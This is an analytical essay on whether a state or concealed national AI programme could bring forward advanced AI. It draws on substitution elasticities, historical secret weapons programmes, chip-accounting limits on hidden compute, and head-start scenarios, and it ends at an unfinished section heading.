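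Conscription is quick once the law allows it, but the United States has not drafted anyone since the early 1970s, and Congress would have to authorise a new draft. During the Second World War the Army assigned drafted technicians and young scientists to the Manhattan Project, where they did useful work, but most of them supported the war. A conscripted researcher can hold back good ideas, which is harder for a supervisor to detect than an electrician's faulty wiring. Hymans's history of nuclear programmes also suggests that scientists do poorly when rulers try to command results. Some researchers would probably resign or leave the country before the draft reached them.

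### Whether staff can replace chips

A project short of researchers might use more chips to run many experiments where a better researcher would have chosen a few, while one short of chips might use more researchers to design each experiment more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, each input can largely stand in for the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

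*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The paper's first version puts σ at 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes.

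The second version counts experiments close to the size of the best current models. Computing got cheaper, but those models grew faster than prices fell, so the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if large experiments were essential. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

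The choice of σ greatly affects the result. Suppose a project has ten times the researchers and the same chips, and the model gives staff and compute equal weight. At σ = 2.58, effective research effort rises 4.6-fold, which λ = 0.5 reduces to 2.1-fold. At σ = 0, it does not rise at all. The results are the same for a project with ten times the research chips and the same staff, although it could still use the extra chips to train a larger model with existing methods.

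The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is correct. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the numbers. Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements. They also assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which, as they admit, could make the second version badly wrong. The first version is also doubtful, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

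How well researchers can substitute for compute may depend on the kind of research. They can test many ideas on small models, where careful thought saves compute. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and researchers can only find this out with a large run. Forecasters should try both values of σ and be suspicious of any estimate based on increasing only chips or only staff.

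### AI systems as researchers

AI systems could ease the talent limit by doing research themselves, and companies already use them heavily. In its IPO filing, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. It also reported that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

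These are the company's own figures, and it published them to sell shares. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan. A company that misstates facts in such a filing can face lawsuits, so the figures may well be accurate. However, they measure code, which is a problem because an AI system may write longer programs than a person would, or tools that nobody would have bothered with before.

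If 45 times the code meant 45 times the research labour, progress would be almost seven times as fast even at λ = 0.5. Outside measurements have not found even a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. One explanation is that writing code was only part of the job. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and now spend none, they can do at most 1.7 times as much research, because the remaining work takes as long as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this limit in a model in which better AI gradually shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In such a model, the gains stay small while that share is large and grow quickly once it nears zero.

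Chips may be the other explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and training, along with human labour, as possible bottlenecks on research by AI. The dispute over σ matters much more for this kind of research. Whitfill and Wu show that if staff and compute are substitutes, AI systems doing research could improve their own software faster and faster with no new chips, as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If the two are complements, a million such systems would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

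AI systems that do research run on chips, so using them turns part of the talent shortage into a larger demand for compute. This favours a state that has pooled its country's chips and has access to the best models. It helps a state with neither much less, and it does not yet ease the shortage of electricians. Private laboratories already use AI in their research, so a forecaster should credit a state project only with the AI labour it adds to theirs.

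## What concealment costs and how large a hidden programme could be

A secret state AI project would need the same chips, text and people as an open one, but the state would have to get them without outsiders noticing. How hard that is depends on whether the state wants to hide that a programme exists, what a visible programme is for, or how large a suspected programme is.

### Existence, purpose and size

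Syria hid the existence of a nuclear reactor that it began building in its eastern desert around 2001 with North Korean help. The reactor could have made enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs a year. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but did not know what it was until early 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September, when American officials thought it was nearly ready to run.

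The Manhattan Project mainly hid its purpose. Its plants employed 125,000 people and were too large to hide, but most of the workers did not know what they were making. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, asked about the spending in 1943 and dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. The public learned the purpose on 6 August 1945, just under three years after the Army took over the project.

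Soviet intelligence learned of the Allied work in 1941, when it obtained British papers on the bomb. It later had several informants at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. According to Fortune (2024), they helped the Soviet Union build its own arsenal quickly. Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

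The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme. It signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Western governments suspected cheating, especially after anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Those governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

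| Programme | Mainly hidden | Years hidden from the public | Years hidden from rivals | Size | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Purpose | Just under 3 | None (Soviet Union) | 125,000 workers at peak | Spies, then Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Size | About 19 | About 16 | Up to about 60,000 workers, by later estimates | A defector |
| Syrian reactor | Existence | About 6 | About 6 | One reactor | Photographs from inside |
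| Chinese lithography project | Existence | About 6 | Unknown | Thousands of engineers | Insiders who spoke to Reuters |

All four secrets came out at least partly through people or pictures from inside the programmes. The table can only include programmes that somebody found, so it is weak evidence of how long the best-kept secrets last.

More people means more possible leaks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A simple model captures both:

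chance of staying secret = e^(−leak rate × people × years)

The leak rate is the chance that one insider gives the secret away in a year. For a three-year programme, with invented leak rates:

| People who know | Leak rate of 1 in 10,000 | Leak rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 86% |
| 50,000 | Almost 0% | 22% |

The real leak rate varies enormously between states. If the Soviet biological programme averaged 30,000 people, its staff had worked nearly half a million person-years before Pasechnik revealed its scale, though many of them knew only a small part of it. The Manhattan Project had spies almost from the start. A forecaster who applies one country's leak rate to another could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

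An AI project could involve fewer people than either of these programmes. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. He thinks AI research is harder to detect than past covert weapons programmes because its only inputs with much physical presence are chips and data centres. But the field is so small that colleagues would probably notice if a few hundred leading researchers stopped publishing and changing jobs, much as Flyorov noticed the missing physics papers.

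### China's lithography project

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the most detailed recent account of a concealed technical programme. It describes a Chinese state effort to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Only ASML sells these machines, at about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

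According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, after six years of government effort. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The team included former ASML engineers, and Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been almost impossible without them. China had been offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) to chip experts abroad since 2019. The builders also salvaged parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and put them back together, earning a bonus for each success. The optics were still the main weakness, because Chinese institutes have struggled to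 match the mirrors that Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, takes months to make.

Reports from 2026 show slow progress. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026).

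The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source, one of the machine's main parts. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives its claimed power as just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. The company expects commercial production in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

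China has got further with an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state company with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company had existed for almost three years but had no website and had disclosed nothing about its work. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

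Analysts had expected China to need about a decade to match Western chipmaking, so a working machine in 2030 would be earlier than they forecast. Because they did not know about the project and left it out of their forecast, the gap would measure their error, not how much time secret funding saved. Estimating the time saved would require knowing how long the same work would have taken with less money, or in the open.

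ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips made with the technology, in 2019. China hopes to go from prototype to working chips in three to five years, although working chips are an easier goal than commercial ones. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists. Much of any time China saves will therefore come from copying.

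Secrecy may still have helped, because the Netherlands and the United States were trying to keep this technology from China and might have stopped more of the engineers and parts from reaching an open project. An American AI project would have less to gain from secrecy, since it would not face export controls on its own suppliers.

### Alarms about programmes that were not there

Governments have also feared secret programmes that did not exist or were much smaller than they thought. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project. In November 1944 an American mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. In the late 1950s American analysts thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. After satellites photographed the launch sites, analysts cut their estimate for 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers.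 In 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but investigators found after the invasion that the programme had ended in 1991.

AI has already had at least one reported alarm of this kind. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he reportedly said he had "heard things". They looked into it and, according to the same account, found no evidence of such a project. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, attributes this account to the April 2026 New Yorker article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", which its reporters discussed in a podcast, Klonick, Farrow and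 Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

One official called the claim a "sales pitch", a remark that Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* also quotes. The officials' search does not prove that China had no project, but nothing public since then suggests it had one in 2017.

Later claims also deserve checking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a crash programme for AGI in 2024, but The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare. Headlines can also misrepresent a project's purpose. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) is about the lithography machine, which could eventually help China make AI chips but is not an attempt to build AGI.

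A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give a rumour. Suppose the chance that a rival has a large hidden programme starts at 10%. If rumours would appear 60% of the time when there is a programme and 30% of the time when there is none, hearing one raises the chance to:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18%

If companies and officials would spread such rumours just as often without a programme, the chance stays at 10%. A claim is therefore not evidence of a programme if its source would have made it anyway, for instance because it wanted funding.

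A false alarm can still affect timelines, because a government that believes a rival has a hidden project may start a real one, as the United States did in 1942.

### How much computing power could be hidden

A hidden AI project needs chips, and outsiders can count most of those. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A hidden project would therefore have to get its chips from known manufacturers, whose output analysts can estimate.

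Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They speak of chips, but Epoch AI's 20.2 million counts H100-equivalents, so a million can stand for a million H100s. In 100 days, at 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, they could do:

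1 million × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A hidden training run of 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about seven times the compute used to train Grok 4. Using 8-bit numbers would double the hidden run's compute. If the largest open training run keeps growing 4x to 5x a year, it would reach 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP between September and December 2026. A hidden project of this size would therefore match the open trend at that point, with one twenty-seventh of the chips in Berg and Ho's open national project.

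The figure of one million is an estimate based on judgement, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. If one state secretly held all 4.5 million untraced chips, it could do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, but many of them probably belong to ordinary small companies in different countries. The count is also for the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and the same share stayed unaccounted for, the estimate would rise from one million to 2.5 million.

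Cost is a second check on how large a hidden programme could be. At about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the data centre, a million would cost $50 billion. That is about half of the roughly $100 billion the United States spent on all its intelligence agencies in 2023, so even a rich state would find it hard to hide for long.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed sites of 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the last row below applies their estimate from chip accounting:

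| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.07% | Detection infeasible | Detection infeasible |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% | Hard to detect | Harder still |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 7% | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 70% | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out |
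| 1 million | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 times | Detectable | Roughly the upper limit |

The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, rests on one open study, in which Koopmanschap and Barten used a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in their sample and missed all four below that. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that nobody has studied deliberate concealment very thoroughly.

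A single site with a million H100-equivalents would be about as large as Colossus 2. The sites that analysts cannot rule out are at most a tenth of that size. Even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 145 days to match the 2025 Grok 4 training run.

The lack of any discovery is also evidence, but mainly against large sites. Suppose again that the chance of a hidden programme starts at 10%. If other states would have had a 70% chance of finding it by now, their failure to find it lowers the chance that it exists to about 3%. If the programme is small enough that they would have had only a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that it exists falls only to about 8%.

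In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected chip tracking to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Epoch AI's figures support this. It has traced 78% of the chips to an owner, but the data centres it has located hold only 15%. The 15% is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites.

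Counting chips limits a state's ability to hide a programme's existence much more than its ability to hide the programme's purpose. A chip with a known owner in a known building could still be used to train a secret model. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking how known data centres are used as a separate task from finding hidden ones. Secret use of known chips matters most for the United States, where companies already own far more chips than any hidden site could hold.

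Research is even harder to limit. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these improvements with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. But a hidden team would eventually need more computing power to find out which of its ideas still worked at full scale.

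### What secrecy does to speed

Secret programmes usually divide staff into compartments, so that each group knows only what its task requires. A source told Reuters that teams in the Chinese chip effort "don't know what the other teams work on". This limits what one spy can steal, but it also stops people from spotting one another's mistakes. Engineers who stored uranium at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's site in Tennessee, did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger.

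Feynman also recalled that a group of young technicians worked much faster after the Army let him tell them what their calculations were for. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three, which is nine times the pace. This is one man's recollection, though, and the group also found better ways to organise the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, persuaded the Army to give up some secrecy for speed by letting his scientists discuss their work freely with one another.

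Compartments would probably hurt an AI project too, because researchers who don't know which experiments have failed may repeat them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that a national project would not be easy to set up and secure.

Security clearances shrink the pool of possible recruits, and recruiters for a secret programme have to hire people without telling them what the job is. One former ASML engineer was surprised to receive an identity card with a false name along with his bonus. Staff on Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. Conditions like these may increase working hours, but many AI researchers with other offers would refuse them.

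A hidden project also has fewer suppliers. A government can still give a project priority over other buyers if it hides only the project's purpose, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. If the project's existence is also secret, the government cannot openly issue priority orders, merge laboratories or guarantee to buy the output of a new chip plant, so it would lose most of the powers that could make a state project faster than private companies.

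A hidden project has no customers, so the state has to pay for everything, and there are no complaints from millions of users to show where the models fail. But the project could use all of its chips for research and training, so a million chips would do as much of that work as two million at a company like OpenAI, which needs about half of its chips to serve customers.

No study measures how much secrecy slows a whole project, so a forecaster has to try several values. In the earlier example, quadrupled spending shortened a seven-year project to 4.5 years. If secrecy made every step 20% longer, the project would take 5.4 years, and more than a third of the time saved by the extra spending would be lost. If secrecy made every step 56% longer, the project would take seven years again.

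Secrecy can also save time by avoiding residents' objections to data centres and legislators' debates over budgets. But an open project can get some of the same speed from emergency powers, which were a large part of how the Manhattan Project acquired its land so quickly.

Keeping results secret can also slow rivals. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which could have alerted the Germans to their mistake about the material.

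A hidden programme can also use other people's work without sharing its own. It can read published papers, download publicly released models, and steal what has not been released. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, which helps explain why the project took only four years. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the security of American AI laboratories to Swiss cheese, according to Fortune. A stolen model could give a state the benefit of a training run that it lacked the chips to do itself.

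Copying helps a hidden programme most while it is behind the open laboratories. Once it catches up, it has to find new ideas with a smaller team, fewer chips and nobody outside to check its work.

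## Turning extra resources into years

A forecaster can convert a state programme's computing power into time saved. The simplest way is to estimate how long the leading company would take to reach the same amount by itself. The leading companies' computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so even a large advantage is usually worth months, or at most a year or two.

### The head-start formula

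Suppose the leading company's computing power grows by a factor of g each year, so that after t years it has g^t times as much as today. A state programme has k times the leader's present computing power. The leader reaches that level when g^t = k, which gives:

head start in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) − d

Here ln is the natural logarithm and d is the start-up delay, the time the programme spends merging staff, adapting software or waiting for chips while the leader keeps growing. Subtracting all of d assumes the programme makes no progress until it is ready. If the merged laboratories keep working and receiving chips, the programme loses less time than d.

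If we take k = 4.5 for the gain Berg and Ho expected from pooling, with g = 5 and no delay, the head start is 1.50 ÷ 1.61 = 0.93 years, close to their "about a year". With k = 10, the head start is 1.43 years.

These figures are too high if algorithms also improve. By the time the leader has ten times its present computing power, it will also make better use of it. If everyone's algorithms improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold, and a tenfold advantage is worth 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years. The table gives the head start in years before any delay:

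| k | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 5, with algorithms improving 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.85 |

The same advantage is worth more when the leader grows slowly, and there is good reason to expect slower growth. By Epoch AI's count, the supply of new chips is growing only about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their chip use quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

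As the leading companies take a larger share of AI chips, a state has less left to pool. At the end of 2025, the United States' total stock of AI chips was about eight times OpenAI's. If OpenAI's stock quadruples again in 2026 and the national total grows 2.5x, the ratio will fall to about five. An American project could not then reach k = 10 by pooling, because it would need about 70 million H100-equivalents and the whole country would have only about 36 million.

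Building extra capacity instead uses up much of the gain, because by Epoch AI's rule each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. A state that ordered a tenfold advantage would get a head start of 1.43 years but wait an extra year for it, for a net gain of 0.43 years. Measured in effective compute, the head start is only 0.85 years, so the extra wait would cancel it. A smaller addition also helps little, since 40% more chips gives a head start of less than three months at g = 4.

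### When the programme has fewer chips than the leader

If k is below 1, the logarithm is negative and the formula gives a lag. A hidden programme with a fifth of the leader's computing power is a year behind at g = 5. If it can use the same algorithms as the leader, the lag in effective compute is about seven months.

Such a programme would bring forward the first arrival of advanced AI only if it had better algorithms or the public leaders slowed down. To make up for having a fifth of the leader's chips, its algorithms would have to be five times as efficient as the leader's, which is about a year and a half of progress at a threefold gain per year. The programme would also have to keep those algorithms secret, or the leader would copy them.

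A state whose AI programme is behind can still bring forward the date when it gets advanced AI. In Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, China's share of the world's AI chips stays at about 12–14%, but the part it uses to develop AGI rises from 2% or 3% of the world total to 12% by the end of 2027. Pooling chips in this way gives China's AGI development four to six times the computing power it would otherwise have. The forecast has the leading company's computing power growing 3.4x a year, and at that rate the increase brings China's date forward by 1.1 to 1.5 years. But the leading American company has 20% of the world's chips by then, so China is still about five months behind it and the date when advanced AI first arrives does not change.

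A forecaster should therefore say which date an estimate refers to. A defence ministry may care most about when a rival state gets advanced AI, whereas AI timelines usually refer to when anyone first gets it. If a Chinese programme provoked an American one, the American programme would need its own estimate.

### Four scenarios

The scenarios below start at the end of 2026. They assume that the leader then has about 7 million H100-equivalents, four times OpenAI's total a year earlier, and that the world has about 50 million. China would have about 5 million if its share stayed at a tenth. The ranges are judgements, with the middle value in brackets.

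| Scenario | k | g | d, in years | Head start, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open US project | 3.5–7 (4.5) | 4–5 (4.5) | 0.25–1 (0.5) | −0.2 to +1.2 (+0.5) |
| Concealed US project | 0.2–2 (0.6) | 4–5 (4.5) | 0.5–1.5 (1) | −2.7 to 0 (−1.3) |
| Concealed Chinese project | 0.1–0.7 (0.35) | 4–5 (4.5) | 0.5–1.5 (1) | −3.2 to −0.7 (−1.7) |
| Concealed project while public laboratories pause for two years | 0.2–0.7 (0.35) at the start, 0.3–2.8 (0.9) at the end | 4–5 (4.5) after the pause | 0.5–1.5 (1), during the pause | −0.8 to +0.7 (−0.1) |

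The open US project is the only one ahead in its middle case. Its lowest k comes from merging the five leading laboratories, and its highest from taking every AI chip in the country and adding 40% more. A government would need to deal with only a few owners to do this, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In effective compute, the middle-case lead shrinks from six months to about one month. An open project could also delay the first arrival if the merger went badly, because it would include the companies that would otherwise have arrived first.

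At best, the concealed US project matches the public leader. It reaches k = 2 only if the government hides the project's purpose and secretly uses chips that known companies own. If the government also hides the project's existence, the limit on untraceable chips keeps k below about 0.4.

For the concealed Chinese project, the middle value of k assumes that Beijing can use half of the country's chips. This share comes from the scenario AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In it, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and its best researchers gradually join a group led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The group gets almost half of the country's AI chips, and over 80% of new chips go to a site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

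AI 2027's assumption about China's share of the world's chips has held up better than its assumption about pooling them. The 10% share in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is close to AI 2027's 12%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14% of the world total. But Chinese companies rent about 1 million of those in data centres abroad. A secret programme could hardly rely on chips whose foreign owners might notice what it was doing, so the remaining 1.8 million is the better starting point.

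There was no public sign of a merger by November 2026. Forkast, a news site, reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, is preparing to sell shares in Shanghai and expects to file by the end of the year. State-backed investors are involved, but a company that is about to publish its accounts is unlikely to host a secret programme. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would keep technology in the country, but they would not pool companies' chips.

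In the last scenario, the public laboratories go two years without increasing the computing power they use for new models. The concealed programme starts up during the pause and then grows 2.5x a year, which requires it to keep its share of new chips. In the middle case, it has almost caught up when the public laboratories resume. A pause that stopped training but not chip purchases would help the concealed programme less, because the public laboratories would restart with far more computing power than they had before the pause.

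If the public laboratories stopped for good, the date of advanced AI would depend on how fast the concealed programme grew. Suppose the laboratories were three years from advanced AI at g = 5 when they stopped, and the programme had a fifth of their computing power. The programme would get there in four years if it also grew fivefold a year, or in seven if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Does computing power set the date?

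All of this depends on the assumption that more computing power brings advanced AI sooner, by a predictable amount. The most direct test so far uses the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

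*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve in proportion to the computing power that researchers have for experiments. Since the time horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon. Adding researchers to the model reduces this effect slightly, from a 50% cut in the time horizon's growth to about 45%.

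Two steady trends do not show that one causes the other, because staff numbers and spending were also rising. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms barely change. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale but flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families are also a small sample.

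That slope gives another way to calculate the head start. With 4.5 times the training compute, the time horizon roughly doubles, which is seven months of progress at METR's rate. This is close to the 0.56 years from the effective-compute version of the formula. If the doubling time has since fallen to four months, the same compute advantage gives a head start of only four months.

The slope also gives an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. At g = 5, a tenfold advantage could therefore be worth from about five months to a year.

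The model assumes that chips, not human or AI researchers, limit algorithmic progress, so it rules out AI systems that speed up their own improvement without more chips. By contrast, METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on computing power will slow the trend somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly compensate. It also predicts that AI will probably automate much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

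The two views lead to very different estimates of how much a slowdown in computing growth would delay AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 plans, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. When they allowed for the flattening at the top, the delay to a one-week time horizon rose from two years to seven.

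AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a model in which AI does speed up research. It found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted in AI 2027. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it by only six months to a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

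State money could matter much more if growth in private investment were about to slow. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a government that kept computing power growing at its old rate would avoid a four-year delay in AI reaching one-month tasks. According to the METR paper, a system with a 39-minute time horizon needs about eight doublings to reach a month of work, which takes 4.8 years. A one-off doubling of the time horizon saves only seven months of that, but growing half as fast adds another 4.8 years.

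#### Algorithms and experiments

The gaps between companies suggest that chips explain only part of who is ahead. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates gave Anthropic 68% of OpenAI's computing power and Google DeepMind 91%. At g = 4, Anthropic should have been about three months behind OpenAI, or two in effective compute. This fits reasonably well with AI Futures Project's estimate of zero to two months between the top American companies. But DeepMind had a third more computing power than Anthropic, and by May 2026 Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind Anthropic in coding tasks. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap, so this is weak evidence against the formula, but it shows that a few months' advantage in chips can disappear.

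The largest training run may be an even poorer guide. In early 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Models kept improving anyway. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and training computing power for research and experiments rather than final training runs. Dean put experiments at only 4% of OpenAI's computing power that year, though he forecasts that the leading company's share will reach 35% by late 2027.

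If research depends on experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a programme with ten times the computing power would eventually have better algorithms too. In their model, this raises its head start from 0.85 years back towards 1.43 years. A state project that put all its chips into one giant run might therefore gain less than one that ran thousands of experiments.

That extra gain requires experiments that nobody else is doing and results that nobody else can copy. Pooling existing laboratories adds few new experiments, because their chips were already running experiments for separate companies. The small gaps between those companies suggest that they also learn from one another quickly.

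#### A missing idea

Advanced AI may also need an idea that nobody has had yet. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes Americans as nearly unanimous in expecting AGI to emerge from larger language models, and Chinese researchers as more divided. The Chinese state is already paying for at least one alternative. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a project in Wuhan combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, with plans to extend it nationwide. If something like this were necessary, counting chips would be a poor way to tell who was ahead.

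Suppose an idea is still missing, and there is about a 10% chance each year that someone finds it. Computing power will be sufficient at the start of 2030 on the present trend, or a year earlier with a state project. The project brings the arrival forward only if someone finds the idea before 2030. Counting from the start of 2027, the chance that the idea has been found averages about 22% over 2029, so the expected gain from the one-year head start is 0.22 years, or under three months.

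The state could also pay more people to look for the idea. If that doubled the yearly chance of finding it, the average wait would fall from ten years to five. But adding researchers brings weak returns, so doubling the chance would be expensive.

### Adding the result to a forecast

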